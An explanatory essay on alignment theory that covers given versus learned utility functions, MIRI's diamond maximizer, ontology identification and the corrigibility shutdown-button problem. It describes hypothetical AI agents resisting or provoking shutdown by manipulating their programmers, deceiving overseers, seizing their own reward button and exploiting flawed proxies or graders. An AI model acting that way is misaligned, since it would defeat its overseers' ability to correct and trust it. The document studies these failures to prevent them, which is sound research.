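# Why alignment researchers study agents with a given utility function before agents that must learn one

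## What it means for a utility function to be given or learned

AI alignment is research on building AI systems that pursue what their designers or users want. Theorists usually model such a system as an agent, which picks actions by their expected results, and its goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. Nobody has written down a utility function for the things people care about, but in much of alignment theory, researchers assume that somebody has and work out what an agent would then do. They know this assumption is false, but they use it as an idealisation so that they can analyse the rest of the problem. They could have started with agents that must estimate the function from data. Many did not, for reasons that depend partly on which problems they thought they could make progress on and partly on what "given" means, since the word covers three different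 situations.

### Utility, reward and proxy

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker who can take an umbrella or leave it at home. The walker most prefers to stay dry with free hands (utility 10), then to stay dry but carry the umbrella (5), and least prefers to get wet (0). The chance of rain is 0.6.

| Action | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
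|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

The last column holds the expected utility of each action, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Leaving the umbrella gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it gives 5 for certain, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes it.

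The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes are worth 8, 4 and 2 instead, the ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella is now the better action, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it. Only the scale is arbitrary, in that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which action is best. Anyone who wants to give an agent a utility function therefore has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as how to rank them.

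If a machine packs the walker's bag, she can reward it by pressing a button whenever she comes home content. The reward is a numerical signal that stands in for what she wants. It is distinct from the outcome, because a machine that could press the button itself would collect the reward even if she got soaked.

A proxy is any measurable or learned stand-in for the true utility function. Suppose the machine reads a moisture sensor in the walker's coat and scores 1 for dry and 0 for wet. At a 60 per cent chance of rain, taking the umbrella is the better choice by both the sensor score and her own utilities. At a 1 per cent chance, her expected utility is 9.9 for leaving it and 5 for taking it, but the expected sensor score is still higher for taking it, 1 against 0.99, because the sensor does not measure the nuisance of carrying it. Value learning is the problem of building a machine that learns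 what the walker values, from her choices, complaints or anything else it can observe, and then acts on what it has learned. Acting on it is a separate requirement, because a machine might learn her tastes in detail and still pack according to the sensor.

### Who has the function

When researchers call a utility function given, they assume that it exists in full. They do not always assume that the agent has it.

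In the simplest case, the programmers type the utility of each outcome, such as 10, 5 and 0, into the machine. The machine may still have everything to learn about the weather, but it has nothing to learn about its goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, used a goal of this kind in a 2015 post on its approach. The goal was to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

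Alternatively, only the walker has the numbers, and the machine must learn them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, works on this assumption. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes it as an agent trying to identify the reward function that another agent is maximising, then maximising that function itself. Nobody has to be able to write the function down, but the approach still assumes that the human has one, which people dispute. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates four claims that are often made together: that the first human-level general AI will behave as if it maximised a utility function, that AI far beyond human level will do so more and more, that utility functions are a useful model of human preferences, and that a person's values would converge on such a function after enough reflection.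 One can accept the claim about superhuman AI and reject the one about human preferences. Behavioural economists have built other models of human choice because the utility model predicts some choices badly. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, raises a different objection, that some objectives are independent of one another and cannot be reduced to a common measure. If that is right, there may be no single function for the machine to find.

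In the remaining case, only the experimenter has the function. Soares imagines programmers who train a system to make diamond by labelling sample outcomes with the number of carbon atoms bonded in the right way. The system gets these labels but not the exact rule the programmers used to produce them. Researchers like this arrangement because they can compare what the system learned with the true function, which nobody can do for real human values.

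Results from one of these situations do not automatically apply to another. A theorem about an agent that already has its utility function does not show how hard that function would be to infer. An experiment with a hidden function can measure how well a learner recovers it, but the experimenter chose that function, and human preferences may be much less tidy.

### MIRI's reasons for starting with reliable pursuit

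MIRI argued explicitly for starting with an agent that is given its utility function. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divide the alignment problem into three challenges. The first is to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has. The second, which includes value learning, is to specify goals that are good. The third is to make the agent tolerant of error. Since early systems will contain mistakes, the agent should help its programmers correct it, or at least not resist. Soares and Fallenstein call this property corrigibility.

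The researchers give most of their space to the reliable pursuit of a given utility function. The simplest reason is that it offered the most questions on which anyone could make progress at the time. They also wanted topics that few others were studying, that would help with building aligned systems in particular, and that people could not safely leave to AI systems. A capable system could improve its own vision, but it would be foolish to let a system with reasons to deceive its programmers design the safeguards against deception.

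A deeper reason is that writing down the utility function does not finish specifying the agent. The umbrella table came with its actions, its two states of the weather and its probabilities already filled in. An agent in the real world has to work these out itself, while being part of the world it is modelling. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the agent plays against an exact copy of itself. The two are bound to make the same move, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. An agent using standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying its own, and so it defects. The payoffs are already completely known, so learning them more accurately would not help.

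Their four research topics under reliable pursuit all arise for almost any goal. The topics are decision theory, which the example comes from; the construction of realistic world-models; logical uncertainty, which concerns an agent that knows the relevant facts but has not had time to compute what follows from them; and "Vingean reflection", the problem of reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself.

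In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, an earlier version of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider the objection that alignment research should concentrate on value learning, or on constraining AI systems, instead of on what looks like general AI theory. They answer that an idealised solution, even one that nobody could run, provides the concepts for judging practical ones, as search trees did for chess programs. Without such a solution, engineers would have to judge their heuristics by intuition. Soares and Fallenstein also warn that the theory might not develop on its own, because poorly understood methods could be good enough to produce a very capable system but not an aligned one.

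These reasons are not equally strong. How tractable or crowded a topic was in 2014 has no bearing on which problem matters more, and Soares and Fallenstein never claim it does. They call a solution to value learning "vital", and Soares writes that the other precautions exist to prevent disaster while "it is value learning which could enable success". The argument from the prisoner's dilemma is stronger, since an agent that mishandles a goal it was built with will presumably mishandle one it has learned. Some of the work also concerns both pursuing goals and learning them. The agenda lists ontology identification, which means finding the things that a goal refers to inside the agent's own model of the world, as both kinds of problem. But the ordering depends on being able to separate an agent's goal from the machinery that pursues it and study the machinery alone. This is possible for a theoretical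 agent, but much less obviously so for a system whose goal and abilities come out of the same training process.

### Soares's case against writing the function by hand

Soares argues that programmers cannot simply write down a good utility function. If they could, value learning would be unnecessary, and researchers would only need to study agents that are given one.

Soares starts with a superintelligent machine whose task is to cure cancer without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. The machine might well be clever enough to see that its makers did not want this, but that would not give it a reason to do what they wanted. Similarly, people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. The stated goal therefore has to include everything that matters,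 which he thinks no short goal does.

Soares uses two published proposals as examples. Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that a machine would become curious and creative if it sought observations it could learn to compress. Soares replies that such a machine could build a device that encrypts very regular data, watch the apparent noise for a long time, and then reveal the key. The data would suddenly become compressible without anyone having discovered anything. Bill Hibbard had suggested training a system to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then having a machine maximise the happiness that system recognised. The easy way to do that is to manufacture enormous numbers of small animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

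Hibbard's goal went wrong in the same way as the coat sensor, but more severely. Possible outcomes vary along three axes: how many human-shaped things appear happy, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all human experience, the things that appear happy are people, who are roughly two metres tall and matter a great deal. But the goal depends only on the number, which is largest when the objects are smallest, and the smallest objects that can imitate a smile have little or no moral worth. Soares compares this with linear programming, where the best value of an objective lies at a corner of the permitted region, and he quotes Russell's remark that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values.

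Patching the goal does not solve the problem. If the programmers require real humans, the machine may drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. Each patch blocks one way of getting a high count, but the machine still maximises the count. The programmers also cannot rely on foreseeing every way to score well. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit, and the resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby machines. A simulation containing only the features that people thought relevant would not have revealed this solution.

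The last step of the argument depends on Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that human value is complex (no short rule generates all of it) and fragile (a failure along one dimension could destroy nearly all the value). Soares adopts this thesis but says that defending it is beyond the scope of his paper. If the thesis is true, specifying value by hand looks "difficult if not impossible". Without it, the examples support only the narrower claim that short goals go wrong when a powerful search optimizes for them. The oscillator is the only example that anybody built, and it is evidence about search rather than about human values. Another possible response is to make the search less powerful instead of improving the goal. Soares calls this promising but sets it aside, and Taylor et al. (2016) later included "mild optimization" among their research topics.

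He proposes an indirect approach. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in a video, but programmers can train a system to recognise them. Perhaps they can train one to recognise valuable outcomes in a similar way.

### What learning adds

When a value-learning agent misbehaves, the fault may lie in the utility function it learned or in how it acts on that function. Assuming the function is known rules out the first cause, which is much of the appeal of studying simple given goals. MIRI's post uses the diamond example this way, to isolate what nobody yet knows how to do even in principle. Having to learn the function adds four further difficulties.

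1. Several utility functions can fit the same data. The walker's two sets of utilities recommend the same action whenever the chance of rain is below one half or above two thirds, so a machine that watches her choose only on such days cannot tell which set is hers.

2. A learned function has to give numbers to outcomes unlike any in the data. A system that has seen high labels on happy people and low labels on suffering ones may rate smiling animatronics highly, simply because nobody thought to label any.

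3. An agent that acts while it is learning can influence what it learns. It might steer its operator towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, or interfere with the learning process directly, which Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, treats as a problem of agent design.

4. Strong optimisation finds the errors in a learned function. The function will rate some outcomes too high and others too low, and an agent that searches widely for the best score will tend to land on an outcome whose score is too high.

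## The diamond maximizer, an agent with an exact goal and unlimited computing power

All four of these difficulties come from having to learn the goal. MIRI's diamond example avoids them by supposing that the programmers can write the goal down exactly. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky defines the task as describing a program that would turn about as much of the universe into diamond as any agent physically could. The program may need a computer far larger than anyone will ever build, but every part of it must be specified.

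Yudkowsky defines the goal over whole histories of the universe. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and it counts for as long as it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history h is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state:

U(h) = Σ τᵢ(h)

Here τᵢ(h) is the time that carbon atom i spends bonded to exactly four others, measured by a clock travelling with the atom because, under relativity, different clocks can measure different times. A million such atoms lasting ten years are worth as much as ten million lasting one year, so the agent gains by making a lot of diamond, making it early and preserving it.

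This goal avoids the problem with Hibbard's smile recogniser, which tiny animatronic figures could satisfy even though they are not happy people. Even a tiny diamond is still diamond, so an agent that finds some extreme way to raise its score should still make the right thing. Yudkowsky leaves the exact definition of a chemical bond to the reader. Any precise definition will do, provided we are confident that it does not give the highest score to something nobody would call diamond. The goal is exact partly because he assumes that somebody has met this condition.

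Many difficulties remain. The agent's computer is part of the universe it acts on, so the agent has to understand that dropping an anvil on its own hardware would stop it from making diamond. If it rewrites its code or builds other agents to help, it has to ensure that they also keep making diamond. It may also meet agents that can predict what it will do, which requires a decision theory that can handle cases like the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. A huge computer does not settle those cases, because the other agent's computer may be just as large, and an agent can simulate another exactly only if its own computer is larger.

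None of this is specific to diamond. Yudkowsky concludes that the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason alignment is hard. The example supports that conclusion, but it does not show how much of the difficulty comes from human values.

He also describes a simpler version, the "unreflective" diamond maximizer. Its computer is sealed off from the rest of the universe except for incoming sensory data and outgoing motor commands, and it meets no other agents that model it. This removes the questions about self-modification, decision theory and logical uncertainty. The main remaining problem is ontology identification, here finding the diamond in the agent's own model of the world.

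### Finding diamond when the physics changes

On Arbital, a website Yudkowsky used to explain alignment ideas, *Ontology identification problem* describes how the programmers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, since there could be something underneath quarks. Even if they do know, they may not know how the agent's model represents carbon.

The second gap is easiest to see in AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI considers every program that could predict its sensory inputs and rewards. If AIXI has a webcam, its programmers can tell what the predicted bits mean by comparing them with the webcam's output, but they do not know what the rest of the program represents. The program may contain a detailed model of every atom, but there is no general rule for finding that model and counting the diamonds. The Arbital article gives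 the far-fetched example of a program that predicts well by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. To count diamonds, somebody would have to find the concept of diamond in that civilisation's thoughts.

Suppose the programmers allow only hypotheses they can read. They know the physics of about 1900, so every hypothesis describes a universe of indivisible atoms. The agent stores a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can write a rule that counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent assigns each hypothesis a probability, updates these probabilities based on what its webcam shows, and takes the action with the highest expected count. The article calls this agent AIXI-atomic.

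When AIXI-atomic sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, we would want it to conclude that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, and to keep counting carbon atoms. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" but proposes no formula for it. AIXI-atomic cannot take the step because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest hypothesis it has left is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside this computer, and it is not obvious what it would do as a result.

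Adding nuclear physics to the agent's hypotheses does not help if the counting rule stays the same. The rule looks for type-6 objects, finds none in a nuclear universe, and returns zero whatever the agent does there. Let ε be the small probability that the agent still gives to universes of indivisible atoms, and let D(A) be the diamond it expects from action A if it lives in one of them. Then:

EU(A) = (1 − ε) · 0 + ε · D(A) = ε · D(A)

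The factor ε only changes the scale, so its size doesn't affect the agent's choice. Even if ε were one in a trillion, the agent would act exactly as if it were certain that atoms are indivisible. It would devote all its efforts to a universe it almost certainly doesn't live in, without stopping or asking for help.

We know about quantum mechanics now, so programmers could avoid this particular mistake. But people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be more physics to discover. A practical agent would also run into the problem long before it discovered any new physics. It could not model everything atom by atom, so it would think of an aeroplane in terms of wings when working on aerodynamics and in terms of atoms when working on chemistry. Whenever it found a more efficient way to represent diamond, it would have to translate its goal into the new representation.

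If the programmers tell the agent to ask them what to do whenever its model changes, it has to find them in its new model, and it will have the same problem again if its original instructions describe them as made of indivisible atoms. Rebinding may also involve judgements of value. An agent that has just learned about neutrons will discover that some carbon atoms have two more than usual, and its old goal does not determine whether these atoms count. Yudkowsky's definition includes them, because he knew about neutrons and allowed any number. The article compares this with the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have many but not all of the parts of a human mind. Knowing every fact about their brains would not answer that question.

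A commenter on the Arbital article argued that the whole problem is an artefact of the example. In the commenter's view, diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write out a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it, which everyone agrees will not work for real values. If an agent instead learns what "programmer" means from its perceptions, it can presumably use the same method to learn what the word means under a new theory of physics. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thought this a strange way to describe it. The objection counts against goals written over a fixed list of objects, but it leaves open how the learning would work.

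### De Blanc's translation between world-models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which predates the Arbital article, comes closest to giving a formula for rebinding. De Blanc considers an agent that has a utility function U over the states of an old model, O₀, and comes to believe a new model, O₁. He looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to the old one. The agent can then evaluate a new state s by translating it and looking up the old utility, so its new utility function is U(φ(s)). Since a new state may have no exact counterpart, φ can spread it over several old states with different probabilities.

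His method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. De Blanc also uses a function in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. He chooses the pair to make this quantity as small as possible:

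Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices. The first term compares two predictions of the effect of action x from a state of the new model. One prediction comes directly from the new model, and the other comes from translating the state into the old model, predicting the effect there, and translating the result back. The term is small if the two predictions are nearly the same. The second term makes the same comparison for observations, and the other two exchange the roles of the models, so a good translation lets each model closely approximate the other's predictions.

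De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program searched for the best translation by starting from random values and making small improvements. It found several local optima, and the table gives the best result of ten runs. The last row uses the same translation for a different goal, standing at the third of the old locations.

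| New location | 1 (left end) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old location | 1 | 2 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old location 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But in both models the agent can see when it has reached the right end, so its observations explain much of this result. Inside the corridor, where every location looks the same, the method divides the middle location almost equally between two locations from the old model. Carbon atoms are more like the inside of the corridor, since the agent never directly observes that something is carbon.

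De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to finite models of this kind and takes too much computation for large ones, and he leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change. The method also uses only the structure of the two models, with no information about why anyone chose the goal. In the forum discussion *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant asked about a system that could identify concepts correctly from a narrow set of human answers to factual questions. If this requires an understanding of human values, the information about those values must have come from somewhere other than the answers. Another participant suggested that it came from the assumption that there is a true boundary to find.

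### Unbounded analysis

Soares and Fallenstein used the example of search trees in chess to defend solutions that nobody could run. Yudkowsky calls the study of such solutions unbounded analysis, and he explains it with the history of computer chess.

In the 1830s Johann Maelzel exhibited a machine that appeared to play chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, in 1836, that there had to be a person inside. He was right, but part of his argument was that no pure machine could play chess at all. He wrote that a mechanism such as Charles Babbage's calculating machine can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent can do as he likes. Poe thought this made his conclusion "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration, a priori".

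*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) showed how a machine could play perfectly. The machine considers every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game does end, because the rules make it a draw after a long enough run of moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards to find the best move now. It doesn't need to predict the opponent's choice, which was Poe's difficulty, because it has a reply to every move the opponent could make.

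Nobody could run this program. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He therefore described a practical method, in which the machine looks a few moves ahead and estimates how good each position is, for instance by counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, which required several new ideas about how to search.

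Yudkowsky concludes that someone who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand what the solution has to do. Poe was in that position with chess, and Yudkowsky thinks we are in it with alignment.

Chess was an easier case, though, because its rules define exactly what counts as winning and its pieces never turn out to consist of something else. Shannon could therefore take both the utility function and the ontology for granted. The diamond maximizer is given a utility function but not a fixed ontology, and a system that has to serve human values is given neither.

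Yudkowsky also describes two ways in which unbounded analysis goes wrong. One is to simplify away the confusing part. For example, researchers who want to know how an agent could trust a successor it has designed might assume that the agent can simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do. This makes the problem trivial, but only because the agent is larger than its successor. The interesting question was how an agent could trust a successor at least as capable as itself. Yudkowsky's remedy is to turn the complaint into a new requirement, in this case that the agent must be able to approve the successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

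The other mistake is to put the confusing part into a term that nobody knows how to calculate. Researchers have a complete description of a reward-maximising agent whose computer is sealed off from the world, but not of one that can damage its own hardware. Adding a term for "the expected utility of all effects on the agent itself" to the old formula would not fill this gap, because nobody could write a program to calculate it. Yudkowsky says that a warning sign of both mistakes is that the paper was very easy to write. The diamond problem is open to a similar suspicion, because it requires a definition of diamond with no unforeseen maximum, and nobody has shown how to check for that.

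### Millidge's objection that nobody can build the utility function

Beren Millidge, in work at the AI company Conjecture, argued that agents of this kind depend on a "utility oracle", a built-in function that gives a consistent value to any state of the world. The rest of the agent's program is simple. It updates its picture of the world, generates plans, predicts each plan's outcome, and picks the plan with the highest utility. Millidge thinks this simplicity is misleading because most of the difficulty is hidden in the utility function.

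He makes the case by trying to write such a function for an agent that is supposed to maximise paperclips. He sees two possible inputs. The first is the agent's observations. The designers would then have to know in advance what a universe full of paperclips looks like, and the agent would lose utility whenever it looked away from its paperclips to make more. Any new or broken sensor would also disrupt the function. The second is the agent's internal model of the world. The model can include paperclips that are out of sight, so the agent could look away without losing utility. But the function would stop working when the model changed, and to write it, the designers would need to understand the internal representations of a future superintelligence.

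Millidge admits he cannot prove the task is impossible, but he concludes that real systems will have to learn their utility functions from data. He thinks developers could correct a learned function with better data, and that it might generalise about as well as the system's other abilities because it would be the same sort of neural network. But a strong planner would still exploit the function's errors. Millidge expects this would make the agent's behaviour incoherent and limit how effectively it could pursue any goal.

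Much of this agrees with Yudkowsky. As Millidge himself says, the difficulty of using the internal model as input is the ontology identification problem. But Yudkowsky takes the fact that nobody can write the function even for diamond as a reason to study the problem, while Millidge takes it as a reason to expect a different kind of agent. A learned function must also keep working when the agent's model of the world changes, and Millidge accepts that it would have to grow with that model. Learning the function removes the need to write it but raises the question of whether it generalises correctly. Millidge hopes it will generalise about as well as the system's abilities, but this is a guess based on their shared architecture.

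### Turner's objection to searching for high grades

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, object to the way the agent chooses plans. They imagine an actor that proposes plans and a grader that estimates how much diamond each plan would produce. If training succeeds completely, the actor looks for the plans with the highest grades. These may not be the plans that make the most diamond, because a plan can also get a high grade if the grader overrates it.

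If the grader badly overrates one plan in a million, someone choosing among three plans will almost never come across an overrated one. A search through a billion plans will find about a thousand, and because it picks the plan with the highest grade, it will very probably pick one of them. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse as the search widens, so the extra intelligence that should help the agent make diamond helps it find the grader's mistakes instead.

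Turner and Baker compare two children. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard. At first they behave alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that she gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve standing near the gym teacher. If he becomes clever enough, he may find a meaningless pattern on a blackboard that she would rate at ten million.

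The grader in this argument can be a person, a separate machine or a mathematical utility function inside the agent, so the argument covers the diamond maximizer. Turner and Baker expect that any function somebody wrote to count diamonds would have an unforeseen maximum, which Yudkowsky's condition rules out. Even with that condition, the agent can choose badly, because his function gives values to histories, while the agent chooses between plans and has to predict which history each plan leads to. If its predictions are sometimes wrong, it will tend to choose plans whose results it overestimates. A known remedy is to be more sceptical of very high estimates, but Turner and Baker point out that this assumes the agent's prior beliefs are right, which a theorist can stipulate but an engineer would have to ensure.

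They also notice that the argument applies equally to petting dogs, planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky took the difficulty of simple goals as a sign that alignment is hard for reasons beyond human values, but Turner and Baker take it as a sign that this design is bad. They would prefer an agent that cares about diamond and considers the plans that occur to it, as people do, without searching every possible plan for the one with the highest grade.

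Such an agent might still not make as much diamond as possible. Turner describes values as "shards", learned drives that influence decisions. *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* objects that only some of an AI's shards would concern diamond, and that his account does not show that the AI would settle on maximising diamond after reflecting on all of them. Turner apparently replied that he had deliberately not tried to solve the diamond maximizer problem, and that he considers it a mistake to aim for an exact maximiser of a simple quantity.

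### What the problem is meant to test

Defenders of the diamond maximizer problem say that nobody proposes to build the maximizer. They want a solution because it would show that researchers had become less confused about how to direct a powerful system at a goal. That understanding might help researchers build limited systems out of parts they could analyse and test. Some people have objected that an engineer who wanted diamonds would instead have one system plan the factory and another order the equipment, keep each task within what the system had done reliably before, and put fences around the machines. The defenders agree that a sensible developer should work that way.

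Soares explains the purpose similarly. He thinks most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, and that choosing the goal is a smaller part. He expects the first such minds to be a mess of interacting parts with no tidy place for a goal, whose eventual behaviour would depend on how the system resolved its own conflicts. The diamond problem is to work out how to build something with a clean goal instead. People often suggest training that might make an AI care somewhat about diamonds in some situations, which Soares says misses the point.

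This reply addresses the complaint that the maximizer is impractical, but it is less effective against Turner, who claims that maximising a fixed function is the wrong thing to understand. Critics also point out that nobody has demonstrated a real system that robustly maximises any fixed utility function, and they see no particular reason to think one is practical. If such systems never exist, a theory of how to aim them may have few uses.

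The forum post *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* uses "aimability" for getting an AI system to do what its makers intend and "goalcraft" for choosing good goals, and treats the two as largely independent. The diamond maximizer is an attempt to study aimability alone. The example of carbon atoms with extra neutrons suggests that the two are not completely separate, since an agent whose concepts change may have to make decisions about its goal that its makers never made.

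Language models have changed the discussion of ontology identification. One argument is that any AI system containing such a model already has the concept of diamond, because the model can describe the crystal structure, the isotopes of carbon and how diamond relates to a vast number of other things. If another part of the system represents the world differently, there should be only one good way to match up the two networks of facts, just as physicists can find Newton's mechanics inside modern physics as the special case of large, slow objects. On this view, writing a precise specification of diamond is ordinary technical work for a crystallographer, a geologist and a jeweller. The argument's proponent accepts that it would still be hard to train a system to pursue diamond itself without exploiting errors in its estimates of diamond.

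The argument suggests that the older view of world-models as unreadable was too pessimistic, at least for familiar concepts. It does not show that the match between the two networks would be unique, or that the concept would still apply correctly in situations unlike any that people have written about. Defenders of the diamond problem say that making more diamond in familiar circumstances is fairly easy, but maximising it everywhere is hard. Turner and Baker consider an agent that has a human-like concept of diamond and rates each plan by how strongly the predicted result activates that concept. They expect a search over all plans to find objects that activate it more strongly than any diamond does.

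## The shutdown problem, with two utility functions assumed

If programmers give a diamond maximizer the wrong goal, it is dangerous and they will want to switch it off. But an agent that is off makes no diamond, so a capable one will try to stop them, even if it has no instinct for survival. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a very simple case of tolerating correction, in which an agent should shut down when its programmers press a button.

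"Corrigibility" uses the shutdown button as a small model to show where the incentive to resist correction comes from, not as a design for real agents. It aims to remove that incentive instead of restraining an agent that still has it, so it rejects penalties for deception. An agent with the wrong goal would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways to do so that the penalty did not cover. The paper argues that building a system that runs such a search is a mistake, even if the search will probably fail.

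"Corrigibility" also questions whether making the agent uncertain about its goal would be enough. Suppose the programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist when the programmers tried to stop it drugging everyone. Other researchers have since argued that an agent unsure what a person wants will let that person switch it off.

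### The three-step model

The agent first takes an action, a₁. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which. The agent then takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down. It knows how likely the programmers are to press the button after each possible a₁, and it chooses both actions to maximise expected utility.

Soares and colleagues assume two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may be wrong. U_S rewards the agent for shutting down safely. They call the assumption that programmers could specify U_S "unrealistic". An agent might be halfway through constructing a building when the programmers press the button. If it lets go of its heavy machinery at once, it could endanger people nearby. If it takes the building apart first, some of it has to keep running for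 days. Soares and colleagues set this difficulty aside so that they can ask how to combine the two functions into a single function U, which should meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
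5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

They did not know of any function that meets all five.

### How much shutting down should be worth

The obvious way to combine the functions is to use U_N if there is no press and U_S if there is. The programmers then have to decide how much utility, c, the agent gets for shutting down after a press. Suppose that if the agent leaves the button alone, its work is worth 10 and there is a 0.5 chance of a press. It can instead manipulate the programmers to lower the chance of a press to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but then its work is worth only 9.

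| First action | Utility if no press | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Discourage a press | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

If c is 5, discouraging a press is worth 8.6 and leaving the button alone is worth 7.5, so the agent discourages the press. If c is 12, provoking a press is worth 11.7 and leaving the button alone is worth 11, so the agent provokes it. The agent leaves the button alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25.

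The first two theorems in *Corrigibility* say that there are always such thresholds when a manipulative action costs the agent something and changes the chance of a press. Let v be the utility of the manipulative action if there is no press, χ what it costs compared with the default, p the chance of no press under the default, and δ the change in that chance. The thresholds are then:

v − pχ/δ and v + pχ/δ

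In the example this is 9 ± (0.5 × 1)/0.4, so c has to lie between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues suggest setting c to the most utility the agent could get without a press, which is 10 here. But the safe range shrinks as the agent loses less utility by manipulating. If the manipulative actions reduce utility by 0.1 instead of 1, c has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. A rough guess at c would therefore not be good enough for an agent that can easily influence its programmers.

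Setting c too high may be worse than setting it too low. An agent with too high a c wants the button pressed, and if it cannot reach the button itself, it has a reason to do harm on purpose, because the programmers will press the button if it behaves badly.

### Utility indifference

Even the right value of c can become wrong later. An agent that wins a lottery suddenly expects much more from continuing to work, and so gains a reason to prevent a press. An agent that suffers a loss gains a reason to cause one. Soares and colleagues therefore adapt a technique of Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference, which adjusts the payment for shutting down to the agent's prospects:

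U = U_N if there is no press

U = U_S + f(a₁) if there is a press

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term of f gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from U_S. If shutting down is worth 1 according to U_S, f is 9 when the agent leaves the button alone and 8 when it manipulates the programmers. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 whether or not there is a press, and manipulation is worth 9 either way. The agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, and manipulating the programmers to do so would lower its utility by 1.

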